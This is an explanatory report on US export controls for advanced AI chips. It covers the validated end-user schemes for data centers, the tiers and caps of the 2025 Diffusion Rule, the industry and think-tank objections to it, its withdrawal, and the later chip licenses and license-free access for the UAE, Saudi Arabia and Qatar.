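# Exporting AI chips through trusted US cloud companies: validated end-user licenses and their alternatives

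## How the 2024 and 2025 rules licensed trusted data centers abroad

The United States controls where companies may send the most powerful chips for training and running artificial intelligence. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of these chips, and since 2022 the US government has tried to keep them out of China because officials fear they would strengthen its military and surveillance services. Many other countries want the chips too, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which hope to become AI powers, but American officials can watch a data center in Virginia more easily than one in Riyadh. The underlying question, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank, put it, is how widely the United States should share its AI technology.

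One approach to exporting AI chips is to send them mainly to operators the government has vetted. In practice, these are likely to be hyperscalers, very large cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle that build data centers around the world and rent out the computing power. Since late 2024, when the Biden administration issued the first of two rules on trusted data centers, policymakers have disagreed about whether most exported computing power should go through these companies.

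### What needs a license, and how BIS measures a chip

An export license is the government's permission to make a particular sale abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls. The seller tells BIS what the goods are, who is buying them and how they will be used, and BIS decides together with other departments. BIS usually announces in advance whether it leans toward granting a license (a "presumption of approval") or refusing one (a "presumption of denial"). For some sales it grants a license exception, a standing permission for anyone who meets the conditions. US law also covers foreign products made with American technology or software, so a chip made with them in a Taiwanese factory falls under the same controls.

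In October 2022 BIS began to require licenses for sending advanced AI chips to China. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from November of that year, extended the requirement to many more countries, including Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. It also required a license for sending these chips to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, or in another country under a US arms embargo, even at a site in Germany. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy for some sales to China itself, moving certain chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review. These include chips up to Nvidia's H200, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

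BIS uses total processing performance, or TPP, to decide which chips count as advanced. TPP is a chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers in those operations. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 (1,979 × 8). The chip runs half as fast on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same. The main threshold for control is a TPP of 4,800. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 also qualifies if its performance per square millimeter is high enough, which stops designers from avoiding the rule by replacing one large chip with many small ones. TPP can be added across chips, so BIS can state a limit for a data center or a country as a single number.

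A forbidden user can get these chips through diversion or use them through remote access. In diversion, someone buys the chips legally and then moves them to a user or country that isn't allowed to have them. In remote access, a company in Shanghai might rent time in a Malaysian data center, so that only data crosses the border. Inventories and site visits help against diversion but do very little against remote access, because every chip is where it should be. To detect remote access, an inspector needs to know who the data center's customers are.

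### The Data Center VEU

BIS announced its first scheme for trusted data centers in September 2024. It adapted the validated end user (VEU) program, which began in 2007 and served companies in China and India. Under that program, the government vets a buyer once, and sellers may then ship approved goods to that buyer without a license for each sale. The new version, the Data Center VEU, took effect on October 2, when it was published in the Federal Register (2024). It covered chips, servers and nearly anything else a data center needs, apart from military items and goods under missile or crime controls.

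The site had to be in a country where advanced chips already required a license, but outside the arms-embargoed group. This included the Gulf states but excluded France, for example, where most buyers needed no license in 2024. BIS did not restrict the operator's nationality in this version, so an Emirati company could apply on the same terms as Microsoft.

BIS asked applicants for a list of current and potential customers and details of any dealings with companies on US sanctions and export blacklists. It also asked who could enter the building and who could log in, how the network was structured, which suppliers it relied on, and how much computing power each kind of use would take. *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748*, the checklist for applicants, allows BIS to ask for more.

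The End-User Review Committee made the decision. Commerce chairs the committee, which also includes the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, the committee must agree unanimously to approve a candidate, so any one department can block it, but a majority is enough to remove one. The host country's government also had to assure the Commerce and State Departments that the technology would be safe there, and the committee weighed these assurances along with the country's export controls. A company with a spotless record could therefore be rejected because the host government would not cooperate.

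Approval came with conditions tailored to the risk. The committee might bar people working for countries of concern from the site, or forbid the operator from supplying those countries with computing power above some threshold. The operator had to let US officials inspect the site and its records. It also had to report twice a year on its stock of chips, how it was using them, who its customers were and what they did with the machines. It needed separate permission to transfer the chips to another company or country.

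BIS could suspend or revoke the status at any time. In 2025, it announced that the committee had removed the Chinese operations of the chipmakers Intel, Samsung and SK hynix from the older program.

It is unclear whether any data center was ever approved through this process. Approvals should be public, because sellers may ship only to recipients named on an official list, but no notice adding a data center to that list has been found. The first entries on the list printed in the Federal Register in October 2024 are chip companies' sites in China, left over from the older program. BIS expected only about ten applications, and it rewrote the scheme after three and a half months, which gave applicants little time to complete the process.

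### The Diffusion Rule's tiers and caps

The rewrite was part of BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which extended the license requirement for advanced chips to the entire world, with exceptions, in January 2025, a week before the change of administration. BIS argued that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy chips, and that a worldwide requirement would let it see where chips were going. The Diffusion Rule, as it became known, never operated. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Its design still matters because it remains the most detailed attempt to quantify how much computing power should go abroad and through whom.

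Commentators soon described the rule in tiers. Tier 1 consisted of the United States and 18 close allies: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Sweden, Norway, Denmark, Finland, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. A company headquartered in a Tier 1 country could receive chips in any Tier 1 country without a license, once it had certified that it would not pass the chips on or rent them out for certain large training jobs. Tier 3, the arms-embargoed countries and Macau, stayed under the existing near-ban. All other countries, about 120 by the count in Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, fell into Tier 2. A company's headquarters mattered as much as its data center's location, so an Emirati company's data center in Germany was not treated as Tier 1.

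BIS capped each Tier 2 country at a total of 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 H100s, for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. BIS would normally approve licenses until a country reached its cap and refuse them afterwards. A government that gave the US government suitable security assurances could have its cap raised by up to 100 percent.

Under the small-order exception, a buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a license and without counting against the country cap. The chips had to come directly from the exporter rather than through a distributor, presumably because chips tend to go missing through resellers. The exception's limit would hardly have affected a university or a hospital group, but a company that wanted to train a large model would have reached it quickly, as BIS intended.

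### Universal and national VEUs

A company could get past the cap by becoming a validated end user (VEU). BIS split Data Center VEU status into two kinds, and the Census Bureau gave exporters a filing code for each in *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*.

A company with universal VEU status needed one approval for data centers anywhere outside Tier 3. Only companies with headquarters in Tier 1 could apply. BIS aimed to decide on complete applications within 30 days, and the holder then had to give 180 days' notice before any chips went to a new site. In exchange, the holder could keep no more than 25 percent of its total computing power outside Tier 1, and no more than 7 percent in any single Tier 2 country. The total included computing power owned by its parent and subsidiaries. A US company also had to keep at least half of the total in the United States.

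A national VEU was approved for one country at a time and had to apply again for each additional country. Companies from Tier 1 or Tier 2 could apply, but a Tier 2 company also needed an arrangement between its government and the US government. Each company had an absolute cap in each country, which rose in steps from 633 million TPP in the first quarter of 2025 to 5,064 million in 2027. BIS chose these caps to keep each cluster about 12 months, or one generation, behind what it expected the most advanced models to need.

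Suppose a US company with universal status owns computing power equal to one million H100s. It could place up to 70,000 in any one Tier 2 country and up to 250,000 across all Tier 2 countries. If it filled one country's limit after another, it would reach the total limit in the fourth. It would have to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. If it used its whole Tier 2 allowance, it could place up to another 250,000 in the 18 allies.

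| Limit | TPP | In H100s, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Country cap at its highest, with government assurances | 1,580 million | 100,000 |
| National VEU, early 2025, per company per country | 633 million | 40,000 |
| National VEU, late 2025 | 1,583 million | 100,000 |
| National VEU, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |
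| Universal VEU in the example, one Tier 2 country | 1,108 million | 70,000 |
| Universal VEU in the example, all Tier 2 countries | 3,958 million | 250,000 |

The example company could thus put more chips in one Tier 2 country than all the ordinary license applicants there could obtain in three years, unless that country's government had secured a higher cap. But by the third quarter of 2025, the national VEU ceiling would already have been higher, at 80,000 H100s compared with the example company's 70,000. A company would have needed to own about 4.6 million H100s to place 320,000 in one country under the 7 percent limit.

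BIS also set no worldwide total for national VEUs. Several could operate in one country, each with its own ceiling, and a company could in principle win approval in many countries. Tier 2's total computing power would have depended less on the published numbers than on how readily the committee granted national status and how many governments were willing to make a deal.

Universal status did let a company expand without a new application for each country, but the percentage limits tied that expansion to building in the United States or allied countries. A company at its 25 percent limit would have had to install three more chips there for every one it added in Tier 2.

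### The security standards

Both kinds of VEU had to meet the same standards, set out in BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*. The baseline was FedRAMP High, the strictest level in the program through which the US government clears cloud services to hold its unclassified data. An accredited outside assessor had to confirm compliance every year. BIS added physical requirements, including core server areas without windows and either a roving guard day and night or an intrusion alarm with a response within 15 minutes. Anyone who had worked for the Chinese government, military or intelligence services needed an escort to enter. Operators also had to rid their supply chains of advanced chips and networking equipment from Chinese companies.

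Other provisions protected model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, from theft. BIS applied special rules to unpublished models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a level that no openly published model was then known to have reached. Operators had to store these models' weights on dedicated machines and limit how fast data could leave through each connection to those machines. If someone could copy out the full weights through a connection within six months, the operator had to restrict that connection to a tightly defined interface.

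National VEU applicants also had to explain how they would check that chips had not left the country. BIS suggested measuring how long a signal took to travel between the chip and a nearby secure server. No signal travels faster than light, so a short delay proves that the chip is close to the server.

The cybersecurity and personnel sections were to become binding on January 15, 2026, eight months after the rest of the rule. Applicants had to promise to comply by that date, but chips could have started to arrive before the safeguards were in place.

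*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, describes five security levels that can be used to judge whether the standards were strict enough. The report was published by RAND, a US research organization, and defines each level by the attacker it should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 opportunistic attacks by professional hackers, level 3 criminal syndicates and insiders, level 4 the routine operations of leading state intelligence services, and level 5 those services' top-priority operations.

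BIS did not tie its standards to the RAND scale, and FedRAMP High is hard to place on it because it is a catalog of controls, not a test against a given attacker. But BIS justified the rule largely by the danger that a hostile state would obtain advanced models, a threat the scale addresses at levels 4 and 5. FedRAMP High does not certify that a data center can withstand a determined effort by Chinese intelligence. Someone who takes that threat seriously has reason to find the standards too weak, at least for sites that hold the most advanced weights.

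The arguments for accepting a lower standard are mostly practical. Nevo and colleagues thought that defending weights against the most capable states would take years of further investment, so requiring level 5 would have amounted to a ban. The large US cloud companies already ran FedRAMP High services for federal agencies and could extend a system they knew. Most Tier 2 sites would hold no frontier weights and were more likely to lose chips, so inventories and inspections probably mattered more there than the details of cybersecurity. It is harder to defend BIS's decision to bar itself from adding requirements beyond the published list when it granted universal status, though it could still add them for national VEUs. If the baseline had proved too low, BIS would have had the most difficulty holding the companies with the most chips to a higher one.

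### What the VEU channels were for

Lennart Heim (2025), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, analyzed the rule for RAND the day after BIS announced it. He asks in the subtitle whether export controls can create a US-led global AI ecosystem, a more ambitious aim than keeping chips from China. That aim helps explain why BIS offered hundreds of thousands of chips to operators in Tier 2, which it would have had little reason to do if its only goal had been denial. The country cap made ordinary licenses scarce, and in return for accepting American security rules and cutting certain Chinese suppliers, operators could get VEU status and avoid that scarcity. BIS wrote that the caps would encourage companies to qualify.

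Universal status best suited the US hyperscalers, which had huge fleets, mostly in the United States, and the staff to handle the paperwork. It was worth having only for a company that was already very large. A French cloud provider with 10,000 H100s could have applied, but 7 percent of its fleet is 700 chips, fewer than the small-order exception allowed a buyer with no status. A young American company with most of its data centers overseas would have failed the 50 percent test.

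Universal VEUs also got lighter scrutiny of their customers, the point that matters most for remote access. The 2024 scheme required every validated data center to name its customers in its application and half-yearly reports. The Diffusion Rule kept that requirement only for national VEUs. BIS forbade universal VEUs to train the most advanced models for companies from outside Tier 1 or to support Chinese military and intelligence bodies, but it left them to check their own customers. It also expressly allowed them to rent out chips for running models, as long as such rentals remained legal inside the United States.

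## Objections to the Diffusion Rule, its withdrawal and the proposed replacements in 2025

Large US cloud companies stood to gain the most from the Diffusion Rule's company licenses, yet several of them opposed the rule. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft and Oracle, along with Nvidia, lobbied against it before BIS published it. Oracle asked BIS to withdraw the rule and start again, while Microsoft wanted to keep the vetting of data centers but drop the numerical limits. The AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI thought much of the rule was worth keeping.

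### Caps and Chinese suppliers

Opponents warned that buyers who couldn't get enough American chips would turn to China. Microsoft's February 2025 blog post *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* reported that customers in Tier 2 countries already doubted they could buy enough computing power in the future. Microsoft compared the situation with 5G mobile networks, where Chinese companies had expanded rapidly abroad a decade earlier. According to Semafor (2025), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that Beijing was using the rule to argue that countries couldn't rely on the United States.

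Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at Oracle, gave a technical reason for the same worry in *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* (Glueck, 2024). AI work can be spread across many chips, so a buyer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. A Chinese supplier wouldn't need to match Nvidia's best chip if Beijing subsidized enough inferior ones. In comments on the draft, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, also argued that caps would give Chinese chipmakers an opening (ITIF, 2025). Nvidia warned in its statement that the rule would squander America's technological advantage, but it named no Chinese competitor.

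Anthropic disagreed. It wrote in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 910C, did half as much computing per watt as Nvidia's GB200. Only about a fifth of Huawei's earlier 910B chips were made without defects, and Chinese software was also far behind. Chinese AI companies were stockpiling and smuggling American chips, which suggests that Huawei couldn't meet demand at home, let alone in other countries such as Poland or Brazil.

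Glueck conceded that Chinese chips might be inferior for now, so the two sides differed mainly over how long that would last. Anthropic had the better evidence for the period the caps covered, which ran only to 2027. But a government that chooses a supplier for its data centers may be stuck with that supplier for much longer. A cap can also drive customers away long before their country reaches it, if they want to know today that they can expand later.

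The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, described in *The AI Diffusion Framework* how China could gain from the rule without selling any chips. The rule restricted exports of the most advanced closed models but exempted openly published ones. CSIS argued that this gave Tier 2 countries an incentive to build on open models, of which China was the most prolific producer. CSIS also rejected the common defense that the caps mattered to only a handful of countries because most data centers were already in the United States and Tier 1 countries. That defense is weak because the caps were meant to govern future growth.

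### Complexity and ordinary cloud services

NVIDIA called the rule a "regulatory morass" of more than 200 pages and complained that it would control technology already found in gaming PCs. Oracle objected to the rule's treatment of ordinary cloud services. In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, Glueck (2025) argued that most AI chips in commercial data centers do routine work such as detecting bank fraud or running business software. He accepted controls on the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and on the training of the most advanced models. But he thought the sites capable of such training drew too much power to hide, so BIS could regulate them and their customers and leave everyone else alone. He also listed practical questions that he thought BIS had not answered, including whether a bank that ran cloud equipment in its own building would have to meet the new security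 standards and whether replacing old chips with new ones would count toward a country's cap.

In February, *America Last?* (Glueck, 2025) argued that no data center abroad could comply with the final text. Validated data centers had to meet the FedRAMP High security standard, which, according to Glueck, includes a control that requires sites to be under US jurisdiction. BIS is very unlikely to have intended to create a license for foreign data centers that none of them could use. If Glueck read the standard correctly, BIS could have solved the problem by exempting applicants from that one control.

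His objection to the percentage limits is harder to answer. The limits applied regardless of what a company used its chips for, so a company that installed more chips for video games in Virginia could send more to Riyadh. If a certain number of chips in Saudi Arabia is dangerous, it is just as dangerous when their owner has more chips in the US.

The formula makes more sense as industrial policy. Anthropic supported it for that reason, arguing that chips and electrical equipment were too scarce for companies to build data centers at full speed both in the United States and overseas. It expected foreign subsidies to draw data centers abroad if there were no limits, and it thought the United States could depend on other countries for computing power within three to five years. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the formula, since an American AI developer benefits if more chips go to American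 data centers.

The small-order exception of about 1,700 H100s a year should have spared most ordinary customers the paperwork. Glueck called an earlier draft almost useless for cloud companies. Anthropic thought the final version was too generous, because a buyer could place an order worth about $40 million without review. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank focused on innovation policy, calculated that a smuggler with 60 shell companies could collect about 100,000 H100s, as many as the largest data centers then under construction would hold (Institute for Progress (2025)). BIS couldn't satisfy both sides by changing the limit, because one low enough to frustrate shell companies would also have caught more legitimate buyers.

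### Company licenses and the largest clouds

The company licenses also raised the concern that BIS was dividing the market in favor of American hyperscalers. An analysis published by Brookings described the limits on middle-tier countries as government-mandated scarcity. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, operators from those countries could not get universal status, so one that wanted a large number of chips had to apply for national VEU status or find a partner with universal status. A local cloud company that chose a partner might then have depended on a business it had hoped to compete with.

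Some supporters saw this as an advantage. According to Glueck, government officials defended the rule as protection for US hyperscalers against global competition, and he replied that the companies didn't need the help. Anthropic praised the rule for ensuring that American firms would carry out the coming expansion of AI infrastructure.

The hyperscalers' opposition seems to have been more to the limits attached to the license than to the license itself. In January 2025, Microsoft said it was "confident" it could "comply fully" with the rule, according to EMEA Tribune's *Google calls for weakened copyright and export rules in AI policy proposal* (2025). A month later, Microsoft asked the new administration to remove the caps but keep the certified data centers, the duties on their operators and the restrictions on use. It also wanted more resources for the Commerce Department, partly to speed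 up approvals.

This arrangement would have suited Microsoft very well, since the company could afford the security requirements and would no longer have had to limit its growth in Tier 2. Microsoft may have been right that vetting does more for security than counting chips, but its proposal did little for smaller operators, which would also have escaped the caps but still struggled with the cost of qualifying.

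In its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), submitted in March, Google supported the rule's security goals but argued that the rule imposed "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers". It asked the government to fund BIS properly and equip it with AI tools to detect smuggling. Google promised a more detailed analysis by the comment deadline of May 15, but BIS abandoned the rule on May 13.

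Oracle's Glueck raised the strongest objections, complaining that the percentage limits left even the 18 allies without a guaranteed supply. He wanted BIS to withdraw the rule and publish a proposal that companies could comment on before it took effect.

### Allies in Tier 2

The rule also split the European Union, placing ten members, including France and Germany, in Tier 1 and the other 17, including Poland, Greece and Portugal, in Tier 2. A draft had listed Poland and Switzerland among the favored countries, but BIS dropped both from the final version. Glueck asked what they had done in the intervening weeks to deserve removal. He also noted that the rule put Israel in the same category as Yemen.

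Smith had just been in Warsaw, where he and Prime Minister Donald Tusk announced a $700 million expansion of Microsoft's data centers. Microsoft reported that Polish leaders wanted to know why their country had been put in a lower tier while Washington was pressing Europe to buy more American goods.

The division fitted awkwardly with the EU's single market, in which companies can trade and invest across borders as if they were at home. A Polish cloud company couldn't escape Tier 2 by building in Germany. Polish users could still have had access to AI, because a hospital in Warsaw, for example, could have rented computing power from a German company's data center in Frankfurt. The caps mainly affected where the chips were and who owned them, which was what mattered to a government trying to attract data centers or build up a national cloud company.

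### What Anthropic and OpenAI proposed

Anthropic wanted the rule to take effect on schedule, even if the administration planned to revise it. It argued that Chinese companies were already stockpiling chips ahead of the May deadline and that a delay would give them more time. It asked BIS to lower the 1,700-chip threshold and have the four departments on the End-User Review Committee choose the new figure. It also wanted stricter terms for countries at high risk of smuggling. Before such a country could host data centers with more than 50,000 chips from US companies, its government would have to align its export controls with America's, act against smuggling and Chinese remote access, and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military. Anthropic was willing to let countries with strong security and export controls move up a tier or receive more chips.

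OpenAI wanted to loosen the rule much more. In March, its vice president for global affairs, Christopher Lehane, sent the White House science office proposals that would keep the three tiers but abolish the country caps (Lehane 2025). Tier 1 would expand to include countries that committed to "democratic AI principles" and posed little risk of diversion. Only countries with a record of letting chips or other American technology leak to Tier 3 would remain in Tier 2. Buyers there could still obtain advanced chips if they met the Tier 1 security requirements and added further protections against diversion. Tier 1 data centers might have to exclude Chinese equipment, refuse work for Chinese military or intelligence services, and be controlled by a company from a Tier 1 country. Lehane also called for coordinated bans on Huawei chips and suggested wider controls on chips for China.

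The two companies differed most over countries with no record of diversion. OpenAI would have trusted many of them from the start and restricted them if they failed. Anthropic emphasized how quickly Chinese firms set up shell companies in third countries. This is a problem for OpenAI's approach because a smuggler can move to a country with a clean record, and the US government may learn of it only after the chips are gone. Although OpenAI's approach would have been much fairer to countries such as Poland, it would also have required the US government to judge whether other governments were using AI democratically, and it is hard to see how officials could have kept trade and diplomacy out of that judgment.

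### The announcement of May 13, 2025

BIS sided with the rule's opponents. It argued in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the new requirements would have stifled innovation and burdened companies, and that giving dozens of countries second-tier status would have damaged relations with them. Jeffery Kessler, the head of BIS, ordered the bureau not to enforce the rule and promised to share American AI technology with "trusted foreign countries" while keeping it from adversaries. BIS planned to publish a formal rescission and, later, a replacement.

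BIS did not list the loss of customers to China among its reasons, but it addressed Chinese competition in guidance it issued the same day. In one document, it warned companies about the risks of using advanced Chinese chips, including certain Huawei Ascend models. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* reported that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world would violate US export controls, but the announcement on BIS's website mentions only risks. In a second document, BIS warned of the possible consequences of allowing US chips to be used to train or run Chinese AI models, and in a third it advised companies on how to protect their supply chains from diversion.

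The older controls remained in force, so most buyers in Poland could keep importing chips without a license, while buyers in Saudi Arabia and the UAE still needed one. The withdrawal therefore spared many allies a future restriction but did not settle how to license large data centers in the Gulf.

Nvidia welcomed the decision, and Lisa Su, head of its rival AMD, told a Senate committee that she was happy with it and hoped for simple rules. Others wanted to keep parts of the old design. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) considered full repeal and country-by-country deals but recommended a revised system of country tiers. At the end of July the replacement had still not appeared. Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration to preserve the incentives for companies to keep most of their computing power in the United States (Warren and Rounds (2025)).

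### The IFP and CNAS proposals

IFP and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that specializes in defense, offered two of the more concrete plans. IFP proposed amending the rule in March 2025, when it was still due to take effect. CNAS published comments on the rule in April, and its researcher Janet Egan wrote a longer report in July, after the withdrawal.

| | IFP | CNAS |
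|---|---|---|
| Who could buy | Small buyers without a license; large ones after vetting, as under the rule | Small buyers easily; larger projects through partnerships with selected governments |
| Security conditions | Anti-smuggling features in chips; possibly customer checks | Protection of model weights, or customer checks for very large cloud users |
| Limits on volume | Lower exception in suspected smuggling hubs, up to 1,700 chips with the features | Cap-like limits for the UAE and Saudi Arabia |
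| Who would check | A better-funded BIS, helped by paid whistleblowers | US enforcement agencies, working with key allies |
| Chips that report their location | Central to the plan | One possible tool for stronger enforcement |

The Institute for Progress (IFP) wanted BIS to attach export conditions to the chip as well as the buyer. Under its proposal, a buyer in a country suspected of being a smuggling hub could import only a small number of ordinary chips without a license, but up to 1,700 if the additional chips had features such as geolocation, which would help officials discover whether someone had moved them. IFP hoped chipmakers would add these features to keep their foreign customers. BIS had already taken a step in this direction with its location checks for national VEUs, as rebuilding.tech noted.

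The plan depended on technology that was not fully ready. IFP acknowledged that existing chips were very vulnerable to physical attack and that security features in Nvidia's newest products could not yet protect a whole cluster. Technology trade associations later argued that location verification was untested and needed years of review. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns to require it, replied that prototypes already worked on H100s and that Nvidia had called a software version feasible.

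IFP also wanted more people to do the checking. It noted that one shipment of smuggled chips had been worth almost twice BIS's budget for export enforcement. It suggested more money from Congress, license fees, and rewards for whistleblowers paid from fines on companies that broke the rules.

The plan only modestly addressed the industry's objections. It left the country caps in place, so Microsoft's warning about Chinese suppliers would still have applied. It also added another list of distrusted countries, which would probably have included Malaysia and Singapore. But it served small operators better than Microsoft's proposal did, because a start-up in Kuala Lumpur can buy a chip that reports its location more easily than it can acquire a hyperscaler's reputation or compliance department. It was weaker on remote access. Location reports don't reveal such access, and the customer checks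 that might have revealed it were optional under IFP's plan.

CNAS gave remote access more attention in *Five Objectives to Guide U.S. AI Diffusion* (2025). It recommended keeping the rule's protections for model weights, which it considered an effective control on training through the cloud. If the administration dropped them, CNAS wanted licenses to require cloud companies to verify the identity of customers who used enough computing power to train a frontier model. Most customers would never use that much, which partly addresses Oracle's complaint about ordinary cloud services. CNAS also urged BIS not to write rules it lacked the capacity to enforce.

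CNAS proposed letting small quantities of chips flow easily and reserving cap-like limits for countries that could overtake the United States in AI. It named the UAE and Saudi Arabia as such countries. The proposal would have removed the insult to Poland and Switzerland, but it would also have concentrated the risk of losing customers to China in two countries rich enough to finance an alternative.

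By July the administration had announced AI partnerships with both Gulf states, and Egan (2025) took these as her starting point in *Global Compute and National Security*. She proposed keeping the training of the most advanced models in the United States and its closest allies while supplying less powerful computing to partners elsewhere. Australia and the United Kingdom would join the inner group, and Brazil and India would negotiate their own agreements. The Gulf states could continue to build large data centers under security safeguards, provided they did not overtake the United States in computing power. Such agreements can be tailored to each country, unlike the tiers. But a company planning a data center in Brazil would have had to wait for two governments to finish negotiating before it knew how many chips it could buy, and Microsoft's customers had been complaining about that kind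 of uncertainty.

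## The Gulf deals and the bills in Congress, May 2025 to autumn 2026

After BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, American companies still needed a license to send advanced chips to the Gulf, but BIS published no formula for how many it would allow or on what terms. The administration negotiated the amounts and terms, first with governments and then with individual companies. The United Arab Emirates is the best case to study because it obtained chips in two ways. American cloud companies brought them in for their own data centers, and a local company, G42, got permission to buy them directly.

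### Microsoft and G42

G42, which Microsoft calls the UAE's sovereign AI company, drew attention in Washington for its past ties to China. In 2024 Microsoft paid $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42 and a board seat, which Brad Smith took, according to The Standard's *Microsoft to invest over US15bln in UAE*.

Microsoft and G42 also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which, despite its name, is a contract between the two companies. They drafted it in consultation with both governments. According to Microsoft, it commits them to meet or exceed US standards on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection and customer checks. Microsoft has mixed motives because it helps hold G42 to the rules while owning part of the company and selling services alongside it. Microsoft could lose its own licenses over a scandal at G42, which gives it a good reason to be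 careful, but an inspector with no financial stake in G42 would be more reassuring.

Microsoft was one of the few companies to get licenses for the UAE under the Biden administration. It used them to build computing power there equal to that of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips, a model from 2020.

### The May 2025 agreement and the licenses

In May 2025, during President Trump's visit to the Gulf, the US and UAE governments agreed to cooperate on AI. The main project is a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which would draw about as much power as five large nuclear reactors produce. G42 is building a one-gigawatt cluster there called Stargate UAE. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reported in October 2026 that the first 200 megawatts should start operating before the end of the year.

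Press reports in May 2025, citing unnamed sources rather than a published agreement, put the preliminary deal at up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies operating in the UAE. According to *Qatar’s 300,000 AI Chips* (2026), a blog post by the software company iFynx, Qatar later got a similar arrangement that lets it import up to 300,000 chips through 2028, with 200,000 for US-run data centers and 100,000 for the local company Qai. American operators were supposed to hold most of the chips in both countries.

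The UAE licenses were slow to arrive. Smith told Semafor that Microsoft had been close to running out of computing power in the country before BIS approved its applications in September (*Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access*). The next licenses went to American customers including Oracle, Bloomberg reported in October (*Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE*, 2025). The Commerce Department approved sales to G42 on November 19 (Pietsch, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, 2025). The department allowed G42 and Humain, an AI company in Saudi Arabia, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, chips from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*).

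The companies and the government used different units, so the table converts their figures to H100 equivalents by TPP. An A100 has a TPP of about 5,000. A GB300 has a TPP of about 60,000 if it counts as one processor, which makes it equivalent to nearly four H100s.

| Date | Recipient in the UAE | Approved amount | In H100s, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Microsoft | 21,500 A100 equivalents | 6,800 |
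| September 2025 | Microsoft | 60,400 A100 equivalents | 19,000 |
| October 2025 | Oracle and other US customers | Several billion dollars' worth | Unknown |
| November 2025 | G42 | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents | 130,000 |
| July 2026 | UAE government, eight US companies, G42 and Core42 | No license needed | No limit in the rule |

If Microsoft counted its A100 equivalents by TPP, G42 received permission for about five times as much computing power as Microsoft's two approvals combined. The administration approved this amount for a single local company within about six months of abandoning the Diffusion Rule's caps. It was well above the rule's country cap of 50,000 H100s, and even above its late-2025 ceiling of 100,000 for a national VEU. The approval is a ceiling on purchases, so we can't infer from it how many chips G42 has installed.

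As a condition of the approvals, Commerce required G42 and Humain to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and put BIS in charge of monitoring compliance. But it was still discussing those requirements with the companies when it announced the approvals, and it did not list them. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (January 2026) raised the idea of publishing them as part of a clearer roadmap for Gulf exports. Publishing them would have helped other applicants, who could read the Diffusion Rule's standards in full but had no comparable guide to what G42 had agreed to.

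According to 3DTested's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*, recent licenses also required the UAE to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar it spent on its own. Like the Diffusion Rule's percentage limits, this requirement ties foreign data centers to construction in the United States, but it makes the buyer's country pay for that construction. It does not prevent Chinese entities from obtaining chips in Abu Dhabi.

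### License-free access

In July 2026 BIS went much further with a Federal Register rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), which kept the general license requirement for the UAE but exempted a list of approved recipients. The list covers UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned corporations. It also includes the Emirati companies G42 and Core42, as well as eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

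The American companies' approval has no end date, but G42 and Core42 lose theirs on April 6, 2027, unless they become US companies by then or BIS approves them again. The rule does not define "becoming a US company." If moving its headquarters is enough, G42 could qualify without changing its owners, staff or customers.

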